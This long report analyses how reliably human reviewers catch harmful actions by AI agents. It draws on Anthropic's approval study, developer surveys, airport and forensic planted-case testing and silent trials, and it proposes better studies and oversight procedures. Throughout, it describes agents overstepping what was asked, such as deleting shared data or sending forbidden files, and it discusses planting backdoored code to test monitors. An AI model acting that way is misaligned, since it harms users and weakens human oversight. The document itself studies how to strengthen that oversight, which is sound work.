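| Share of bad cases | One dangerous command per session, among routine prompts | Similar, since dangerous commands are rare at work |
| Information for testers | They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what | The purpose was hidden, but developers are not normally under evaluation |
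| Reviewers | Paid testers from a vendor | Unclear how many use coding agents at work |
| Setting | An environment built for the study | Unfamiliar code, with nothing of the tester's own at risk |
| Bad cases | Clearly dangerous text, inserted from outside | Probably easier to recognise than an agent's own mistakes |
| Other duties | A coding task | Similar, since prompts interrupt other work in both |
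| Hours | One session, with more than 50 prompts for some testers | Developers may use an agent for months |
| Measures | Refusals of the dangerous command | No false-alarm rate |
| Testers' independence | The vendor recorded the decisions, and Anthropic reported them | Anthropic had an interest in the result |

The study's main strength is that the dangerous command was rare and the testers were not looking for it. Most laboratory tests meet neither condition. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports that people missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving agents' commands. Players expect threats in such a game, whereas a developer trying to finish a feature mostly does not.

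Anthropic doesn't clearly say who the testers were. Its article calls them "paid professional testers", but Willison (2026), a software blogger, quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because a tester who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it carefully.

The inserted commands were probably easier to spot than real dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, dangerous actions often come from an agent that is trying to help and goes further than the user wanted. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy up old work, and it deletes shared copies as well as local ones. A developer has less reason to question such a command than an inserted one because it fits the task.

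Without the false-alarm rate, we cannot tell what the testers were doing wrong. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands too, they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and their d′ was zero. If they refused 3% of safe commands, d′ was about 0.8, and if they refused 0.5%, it was about 1.5. In the last case, they had some ability to recognise danger but a very high threshold for refusing. Clearer prompts would help most in the first case, while fewer prompts might help more in the last.

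Anthropic was also defending a product change. It published the result on 7 August, a week before it began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans. It had measured how often the check blocks harmless actions (0.4% of 10,000 real ones) but published no equivalent figure for the testers. The comparison is also with typical users, and Anthropic's earlier article said that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for somebody who approves every action carefully.

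These faults don't make the 13.6% figure wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for most of them to explain. But the figure describes paid testers working on somebody else's project, so an employer cannot assume that its own developers would do equally badly. They might do better because their own work is at stake, or worse because the real dangers are less obvious.

### How developers describe their decisions

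Developers' own accounts suggest that the testers had reasons to be lax. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and ran a follow-up survey, in which 107 of the 115 respondents answered the permission questions. Of those 107, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers were working in a controlled environment on a project that was not their own.

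In the same survey, about 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. This suggests that a clearly dangerous command inserted into routine work should have stood out, since it would normally be unexpected, yet 86% of the testers approved it.

People may overestimate how carefully they review requests. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said they would read nothing and ship the result if it worked in testing.

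Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these, 64% often did so for at least one type. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% against 67%). An organisation that tests how well its developers review code therefore learns little about how well they approve commands.

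In this survey, developers with more at stake did not report reviewing more carefully. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types without close review more often than the others did. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues point out that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, but they still found the link after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports, but they give reason to doubt that real consequences alone would have raised the testers' catch rate by much.

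### Records of real use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts (93% in Anthropic's earlier article) does not prove that reviewers are careless. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which is software and does not get bored, approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users of the same product can give considered answers. It is weaker evidence that they can catch harm, because a developer may reject a sound plan to change its order or scope, and plans that somebody wants to change are surely more common than dangerous commands.

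The approval rate also excludes requests that users never see. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If users mostly silence prompts they consider routine, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate look worse. But if careless users remove their prompts while careful users keep them all, the 97% comes mainly from careful users.

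*Habituation at the Gate (2026)*, a study of people who review code written by agents, found that reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the latest. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the code or their knowledge of the agents may also have improved. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to count the faults reviewers let through at each stage.

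To look for harm in real sessions, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant roughly deleting data from a live database, or worse. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automatic check.

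Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automatic ones, and 24 of each contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen because the automatic check lets an agent work for longer without interruption, and a longer session gives the safety systems more to flag. The systems may also have flagged a smaller share of automatic sessions than manual ones, in which case the check's real advantage is larger than it looks.

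Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is risky, and that risk would lead to more serious harm in manual sessions. Even in a manual session, a person may not have approved the harmful command at a prompt, because about 48% of active command-line users had standing rules that let the agent run almost any code without asking. The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic assigned the modes at random and graded a random sample of sessions, whether or not they were flagged.

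### Two small studies with more bad cases

Two other 2026 studies gave participants a much larger share of bad requests, and the participants caught more of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

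One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreach actions (40.3%), a catch rate of 59.7%, and wrongly stopped about 6% of the required actions. Some of the overreach was mild. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Without the airport call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. The catch rate therefore depends on whether one agrees with Yan about which actions are overreach.

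In a second group, a model had already allowed 8 harmless actions, so 7 of the 10 prompts that people saw were overreach. This group approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the first group, although chance could explain the difference. The result does not support the idea that more bad cases always make people more watchful.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until somebody checks what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file that contains the full invoice data. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four displays.

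| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

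d′ rises from about 1.3 with the first display to 1.8 with the last, and the threshold c falls from about 0.8 to 0.2. People became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and readier to refuse. Most of the gain came from showing the facts at all. The last two displays contain the same information, and the difference between them could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each one. The fullest display took twice as long as the shortest. For a developer with 100 prompts a day, that would mean about 55 minutes of reading instead of 27.

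### Prevalence and catch rate across the studies

| Study and condition | People | Bad cases among the prompts | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session (under 2% after 50 prompts) | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action | 34 | 7 of 18 (39%) | 59.7% | About 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 45.0% | 8.3% |
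| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 20 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, prompts after filtering | 44 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 53.9% | Not comparable |

Reviewers caught by far the smallest share of bad cases where those cases were rarest, as the prevalence effect predicts. The contrast is more striking because Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues could recognise two-thirds of the unsafe requests only from earlier steps, which the short description left out.

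Rarity alone could also explain the size of the gap. On the bell-curve scale used for d′, the drop from 45.0% to 13.6% is 0.97. When volunteers searched images for tools, the drop from 93% at 50% prevalence to 70% at 1% was 0.95. For radiologists who read mammograms in a laboratory and in a clinic, the drop from 88% to 70% was 0.65.

Other things could also have produced it. Changing only the display, with half the requests unsafe throughout, moved the catch rate by 0.83 on the same scale. The only study in the table with rare bad cases was also the only one with a coding task, sessions of more than 50 prompts and a company reporting on its own product, so we can't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of those differences using this table. Among the other rows, where bad cases made up between 39% and 70% of the prompts, the catch rate does not rise with prevalence. Hossain and colleagues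 say that people who rarely see violations may behave differently, and recommend varying the prevalence in future studies.

### A better study

An experiment that varies the prevalence has to keep everything else the same, which is difficult with one dangerous command per session because lowering the prevalence means lengthening the session. The experimenters could instead give everyone 100 prompts and randomly assign each person to see 1, 5 or 20 dangerous ones. They would score only the last dangerous command, which would be the same for everyone and appear at about the 95th prompt. By then, people who have seen 19 others will have guessed what the study is about, but that is part of how frequent dangerous commands keep people alert.

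A fourth group would see its only dangerous command at about the tenth prompt. Comparing this group with the one that sees a dangerous command at the 95th prompt would show how much the earlier prompts wear people down, without the uncertainty about fast clickers that affects Anthropic's figures. The experimenters should report anyone who leaves before the scored prompt, since the most impatient people may leave first.

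The study needs about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 20% and 30%. With four groups, that comes to 1,160 people, about a hundred more than Anthropic hired.

The participants should be developers who already use the agent, working on a copy of one of their own projects in a protected environment where no dangerous command can run. The prompts should look the way they do in the real product. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)*, most prompts in use show the raw command on a single line. If participants can silence prompts at work, they should be able to do so in the study, and the study should record who does.

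The dangerous commands should come from real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 76 the agent pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it took the right kind of action on too large a scale. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Public reports overrepresent spectacular losses, so the experimenters should add less dramatic cases from companies' own logs. They should also report results separately for obviously dangerous commands and plausible-looking ones.

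To measure false alarms, the study needs harmless commands that look as suspicious as the dangerous ones. *Shall We Approve? (2026)*, a paper on automatic approval, makes them by pairing each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and command. Only the tool that the command runs is different. A developer who refuses both twins is reacting to the wording. One who approves only the safe twin has probably looked at what the command would do. Some pairs should be impossible to tell apart from the prompt alone, so that the study also tests whether people open the relevant files.

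The ordinary false-alarm rate would be the share of routine prompts that developers refuse. With 290 people in each group and dozens of routine prompts per person, the estimate would be very precise. The experimenters should run the automatic check on all the same prompts and report its false alarms alongside the developers'.

The experimenters should also record how long people spend on a prompt and which files they open, but these measures cannot replace the catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

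Someone who does not sell the agent should choose the commands, write down the analysis plan before the first session, and publish the counts for every group. The same developers should come back after several months for a second session with different commands, because one afternoon cannot show how a year of routine approvals affects them.

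## Checking reviewers in live work with planted cases

A test before launch measures how reviewers performed on the days they took it. After that, reviewers get used to the AI, some of them leave, and the AI changes, so an organisation also needs to measure the catch rate during ordinary work. It can do this by slipping known bad cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Real cases alone can't give the catch rate, because nobody has labelled the bad ones that got through.

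Airports check baggage screeners by planting cases in their live work, and much of the evidence on planted cases comes from these checks. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for staff who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. They know of no published test of those reviewers.

### How airports plant threats

Threat image projection is software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' real bags. It works like this:

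1. A screener logs in to the X-ray machine with a personal ID.
2. For 1–4% of bags, the software adds the image of a fictional gun, knife or bomb at a random position.
3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. A message immediately tells the screener whether the threat was fictional. Another message appears if the screener misses a fictional threat.
5. If the threat was fictional, the screener inspects the bag again without it, because the real bag could also contain a weapon. If it was not, staff search the bag.
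6. The software records a hit or a miss under the screener's ID.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its early 2020 version, forbids any sign that a fictional threat is coming. It also restricts access to the settings and requires the system to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. If a system shows a complete prerecorded bag instead of altering the image of a real one, the same screener should not see that bag again within 12 months.

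### What four years of records show

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags.

They first examined how consistent the scores were. Planted images vary in difficulty, so a screener can score well by being shown easy ones. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from luck in which images they saw. The researchers estimated it by repeatedly splitting each screener's planted images into two random halves and checking how closely the two scores agreed across screeners.

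For the first two and a half years, screeners caught fewer than 90% of planted images on average, and roughly 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7. In the last half-year, the same reliability took 189 images. Scores had risen towards the maximum, so the screeners differed less from one another and luck explained more of the remaining differences. The data don't show whether the screeners became more skilled or came to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

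A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, textbooks recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists devised in 1910 for lengthening tests, predicted the airport's reliability figures well. If a certain number of planted cases gives a reliability of r, then k times as many give:

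new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Suppose 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7. With 386 cases, k is 3.86, and the formula gives 2.70 ÷ 3.00, or 0.9. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many cases. At the airport, reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, and no screener saw 728 in that period.

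A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. The researchers therefore compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise the average pass rate of 79% to about 85%. The relationship is useful for comparing groups but too weak to predict what one screener will do with one bag.

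Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items in covert tests. A screener who catches 90% of planted images may therefore catch a smaller share of real threats.

### How long the desk would need

The invented desk could plant one harmful action for every 50 real ones, or 24 a day. Each of the 5 reviewers would see an average of 4.8 a day. If the desk hired enough people to review everything carefully, it would have 13 reviewers, and each would see 1.8 a day. The planted cases would add 2% to the workload. The table assumes, as at the airport, that 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7.

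| Reliability wanted | Planted cases per reviewer | Working days with 5 reviewers | Working days with 13 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 21 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 36 | 93 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 80 | 209 |

The desk cannot assume that the airport's figure of 100 planted cases will be enough, because reliability depends on how much reviewers differ in skill. With a 70% catch rate and 100 planted cases each, chance alone gives reviewers' scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Reliability is then 0.7 only if their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 7 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, reliability with 100 cases falls to 0.37, and each reviewer needs 400 cases to reach 0.7.

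Every organisation therefore has to estimate reliability from its own scores, and do so again when the staff or the planted cases change. The estimate requires dozens of reviewers because it is a correlation across people. A desk of five should instead report a margin of error for each person, which would be about 9 points either way after 21 days.

The desk as a whole gets a useful result much sooner. In 21 days its reviewers would decide on 504 planted cases, enough to estimate their shared catch rate with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing one month with the next, the desk would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 70% to about 62%.

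### Making and refreshing the cases

Planted cases can come from the same sources as test cases, mainly logged errors and edited outputs. Two recent projects that inserted errors to test AI models also offer lessons for planting cases. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first attempt failed. Good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The desk could likewise remove the purchase order behind a payment, so the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

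*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to vet such errors. A checker compares the original and altered versions side by side, without knowing which is which, and chooses the sounder one. The checker then learns what the researchers changed and rates the flaw as valid, ambiguous or invalid. For cases planted in live work, someone other than the case's writer could do this and discard every case that is not clearly harmful. Otherwise, a reviewer who reasonably approved a case could be recorded as having missed an error.

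Each of the five reviewers would see 1,200 planted cases over 250 working days. To avoid showing any reviewer the same case twice in a year, the desk would need 1,200 different cases, even if all five reviewers saw the same ones. Writing and vetting them at 20 minutes each would take 400 hours. The desk could plant half as many, but it would wait twice as long for its results.

Replacing easy cases with harder ones will lower the scores even if reviewers are as good as before. To track reviewers' performance over time, the desk can set aside a random part of its first batch and plant some of those cases every few months. These cases will be as hard as those used at the start and still new to the reviewers.

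### Keeping planted cases from taking effect

A planted payment could move real money if a reviewer approved it, unlike an airport's fictional bomb, which exists only on the screen. The payment system, rather than the reviewer's screen, should hold the list of planted cases and refuse to carry them out. As a second safeguard, the destination account should belong to the company.

Planted cases can also cause trouble later in the process. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has dealt with several such problems since 2015, when it began planting fake evidence among its analysts' real cases. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, police scan every cartridge case from a crime scene into a national database. The laboratory makes its fake cartridges with guns that have no record there, so that a fake crime never points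 to a real gun. It also has fake fingerprint records removed from the regional database when a round of tests ends. Police officers agreed to let the laboratory use their names on the requests for planted cases.

The desk should also ask a few suppliers for permission to use their names, since a careful reviewer may phone the supplier to check a payment. It must keep planted cases out of its statistics, its accounts and any data it uses to train the agents. If it makes a planted case by altering a real action, it must return the original action to the queue, preferably for a different reviewer.

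A quality division that does no casework and reports directly to the laboratory's management runs the Houston programme. At the desk, the internal auditors could choose and schedule the planted cases. Somebody also needs to check the auditors' work. One Houston analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and further testing suggested that the quality division had contaminated it.

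### Measuring false alarms

A catch rate on planted cases means little without a false-alarm rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate one for the screeners, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

The desk makes only about 28 stops a day on real actions, few enough for a second person to re-examine. It should show each reviewer's false-alarm rate next to their catch rate on planted cases.

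The desk can also plant some acceptable actions that look alarming, such as a large but fully documented first payment to a new supplier. Airports that show screeners prerecorded images of complete bags can likewise include harmless ones. Without such cases, reviewers could learn that anything noticeably odd is a plant.

### Effects on reviewers' attention

Planting cases changes how people work as well as measuring it. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, studied this in a job where signals are weak and rare and operators seldom learn whether they were right. In four experiments, they injected artificial signals into the display and gave operators feedback on their performance. The operators detected targets markedly faster, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on.

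The larger number of signals did not fully explain the improvement. People spent more time looking at the display, became better at detecting targets and needed less evidence before reporting one. False alarms rose modestly, but people quickly recognised and reported most of these mistakes. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators using prototype displays of an advanced system. Detection speed matters less at the desk, where an action waits for a decision, but reviewers there would also benefit from reading more closely.

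The improvement complicates measurement. With 24 planted cases a day, about 2.5% of the actions reviewers see are harmful, instead of 0.5%, and people catch a larger share of harmful actions when they are more common. A desk that planted cases for only one month a year would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers do in the other eleven. Planting has to be continuous for the results to describe ordinary work.

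*Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* (Diaz and Hancock, 2025) notes that feedback improves performance on monitoring tasks, though researchers do not know whether it works by informing people or by motivating them. When a reviewer approves a planted action, the desk should therefore explain the miss straight away, while the reviewer still remembers the case.

Immediate feedback after a stop can do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted threat. A reviewer at the desk might likewise release a stopped action after learning that it was not planted. That would be a serious mistake, because about 15% of the desk's stops are of harmful actions, which makes a stopped action 30 times as likely to be harmful as an ordinary one. The desk should finish its normal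 investigation of every stop before it reveals whether the case was planted.

Reviewers may also relax after catching a plant if they think the next one is a long way off. The software should therefore place plants at random times, so that two sometimes come close together.

### When reviewers recognise the fakes

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible fault or an unrealistic scene. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

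Reviewers won't always recognise an odd-looking image as a plant, but the effect on their score could be large. If they recognise a third of the desk's planted cases as fakes and stop them all, and catch 70% of the rest, they will score 80%. They may also start looking for signs of fakery instead of harm.

In Houston, analysts noticed small clues:

- The handwriting on the forms was neater than police officers' handwriting, so the staff who prepared them began writing with the wrong hand.
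- Several fake blood samples with nearly consecutive case numbers arrived in the same rack.
- Fingerprints on a crowbar showed a grip that nobody would use.

The laboratory learned about many of these clues by rewarding analysts for reporting them. An analyst who identifies a fake gets a $10 gift card, and one who calls a real case fake owes the director a dollar. *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that analysts completed 901 fake cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 of them, or about 6%. Some analysts may have recognised more fakes without saying so.

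The analysts handled all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring about the laboratory but does not show how they would cope with harder cases.

At the desk, the clues would more likely be digital, such as an invoice number out of sequence, a supplier with no message history or a record that opens more slowly than usual. The desk could use gift cards too, as long as reviewers report a suspected fake only after they have decided the case. The auditors should give the catch rate with and without the cases that reviewers recognised as fake.

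### Using the results fairly

At many European airports, screeners who score below a set minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores. The fairness of these practices depends on how many planted cases each score is based on and how evenly the hard ones are spread among screeners. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling data over time and using a large, representative set of images when judging individuals.

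Even with 100 cases per person, scores depend a lot on chance. If the desk's five reviewers were equally good, with a true catch rate of 70%, their highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 11 percentage points on average. A manager who spoke to the lowest scorer every month would mostly be responding to luck.

The planted cases are still much more informative than real ones. With 100 planted cases each, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would match or beat one with a rate of 80% only about 6% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on 20 days of real cases.

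A low score after 21 days is a reason to look at the reviewer's cases, ask about workload and offer training. The desk should wait for several hundred cases before letting a score affect anyone's pay or job, and it should compare reviewers only on cases of similar difficulty. If all five reviewers miss the same kind of harmful action, the cause is probably the screen, the time allowed or the training.

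Houston's management told analysts about the programme before it began, promised to treat errors on fake cases like any other quality problem, and met little or no resistance. The desk should likewise tell its reviewers that planted cases exist and how managers may use the scores.

### Why covert tests are also needed

A planted case starts in the reviewer's queue, so it cannot show whether a real attack would reach the queue or what would happen after the reviewer stopped it. At airports, planted images test only how screeners read X-rays, while a covert test can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. Buser and colleagues add that frequent covert tests lead screeners to expect real threats as well as fictional ones.

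The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) says on its archived page *Covert Testing* that the tests aim to find weaknesses in the system, not to catch an officer who misses an object. When officers start to recognise the testers' methods, the testers devise harder ones.

Airport screeners have done poorly in some tests with planted fake bombs. In 2006, screeners at Los Angeles International Airport missed fake bombs or bomb parts in 75% of 70 attempts, and those at Chicago O'Hare missed them in 60% of 75, according to Police Magazine's *TSA Screeners Fail to Spot Fake Bombs* (2007). Screeners at San Francisco, who were tested several times a day, missed about 20%, according to press coverage of a leaked TSA report quoted in Schneier's *New TSA Report*. The leaked report said constant testing had made them more suspicious and more capable. But it also said O'Hare's checkpoints were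 too congested, so testing was not the only difference between the airports.

Pass rates also depend on how hard the tests are. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the odds of catching an item in the hardest class of covert test were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest class. An organisation could therefore raise its pass rate by choosing easier tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office, recommended that the TSA choose its test scenarios according to risk and set deadlines for the steps in fixing the weaknesses it finds.

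An auditor could pose as a supplier and email the company new bank details. The agent might reject the email or propose the change. If it proposes the change, the reviewer might approve it, and a later check might still stop the payment. Each result would call for a different fix. The finance director should know about the test, and the new bank account should belong to the company so that it loses no money if the payment goes through.

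The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a related check in *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing AI. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

Covert tests are too expensive to run often enough for a precise catch rate. Two a month would give 24 a year, with a margin of error of about 18 points around a rate of 70%. Screeners at the European airport faced about 2.5 covert tests each over the four years, far too few to judge any one of them. Covert tests are better for finding gaps and for checking whether planted cases have become too easy. If reviewers catch 90% of planted cases but miss half of the covert attempts that reach them, the auditors should make the planted cases harder.

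Pistillo and colleagues propose a larger version of this check for AI companies. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all its agents' activity and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. The result would depend mostly on the software. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, for example, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering.

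To measure the people separately, the company would have to plant flawed cases among those 50. One a week would be 2% of what they read, the same share as at the desk, and would give 52 a year. If reviewers caught 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate detection in real work, since reviewers may suspect a test.

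## Running trials in service before relying on reviewers

Planted cases measure reviewers an organisation already relies on. Before relying on them, the organisation can bring the AI and its reviewers into real work in stages: a silent trial, limited use with a second check on every case, introduction at one site after another, and a randomised comparison. Hospitals have the most published experience with these stages.

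### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.90 in development and 0.50 on live patients. The live patients differed from those in the development data in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the area under the curve was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of live cases.

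A silent trial shows how often the AI is wrong on current cases and supplies real errors for later tests of reviewers. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, add that it can estimate how many alerts staff will receive. But reviewers do not see the AI's output during the trial, so it cannot measure how many errors they would catch or how readily they would trust the AI.

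The term "silent trial" also covers very different studies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Researchers described and justified them in widely different ways, and the review found no formal guidelines for running them. A buyer should therefore ask how many live cases a vendor's silent trial covered and who decided which outputs were wrong.

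The invented desk could run a silent trial while staff still prepare payments by hand. The agents would propose an action for each payment, and specialists would examine the proposals that differed from what staff did. The trial would cover 19,200 proposals in 16 working days. If 0.5% of them were harmful, that would be enough to estimate the share to within about 0.1 percentage points. The trial would miss cases in which the agents and the staff made the same mistake.

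### A second check on every case

In the next stage, reviewers see the AI's output and decide, and a second person examines every case before any action takes effect. This shows how reviewers respond to the AI's real errors during ordinary work. It also reveals the errors they miss, because the second person checks the cases reviewers approve as well as those they stop. Reviewers' catch rate may still differ from what it would be if they worked alone, because some will relax knowing that a colleague will look again, and others will take more care knowing that their work is being checked.

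Breast screening programmes that use two radiologists already have a second check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that added an AI as a third reader. The two radiologists could not see its results, but examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The AI could add a suspicious case without removing any human check. This is a safe way to start, but it shows little about how radiologists read when they can see an AI's score.

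Carefully checking all of the desk's actions a second time would take 60 hours a day, so the desk would have to start with a fifth of them, which would take 12 hours a day. After 20 days, the second checkers would have seen about 24 harmful actions, so a measured catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. A trial of this size can show that reviewers are performing very badly, but it cannot confirm that they meet a pass mark.

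### Introducing the AI site by site

A small trial often involves enthusiastic staff and plenty of support. Extending it to ordinary sites shows whether other people use the AI as its designers intended, and whether they keep doing so.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 96 of 205 British general practices to receive a stethoscope with software that flags three heart conditions. Those practices had about 702,000 registered patients, but their staff used the device for only 12,725 examinations over 12 months. They diagnosed heart failure no more often than the other practices (ratio 0.94, range 0.86 to 1.02).

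In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes a researcher who said that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and fitted poorly with the record system. Patients examined with the device were nearly twice as likely as others to receive a new heart failure diagnosis. This is weak evidence for the device, because doctors probably used it on patients they already suspected of having heart problems.

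Comparing each site before and after the change can also mislead. In one Scottish evaluation of AI for chest X-rays, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a person to guide patients through the process. If sites start in random order, those that have started can be compared with those still waiting.

The desk is a single site, so it could introduce one kind of action at a time. Before each stage begins, it should choose its rules for continuing and stopping. The rules might look like this.

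| Stage at the desk | Length and extra work | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 16 days, plus specialists' time on the proposals that differ | At most about 0.5% of proposals are harmful | The share is 1% or more, so a 70% catch rate would let through at least twice the tolerated 1.8 a day |
| Second check on 240 actions a day | 20 days and 240 hours of checking | Reviewers catch at least 17 of 24 harmful actions | They catch 12 or fewer |
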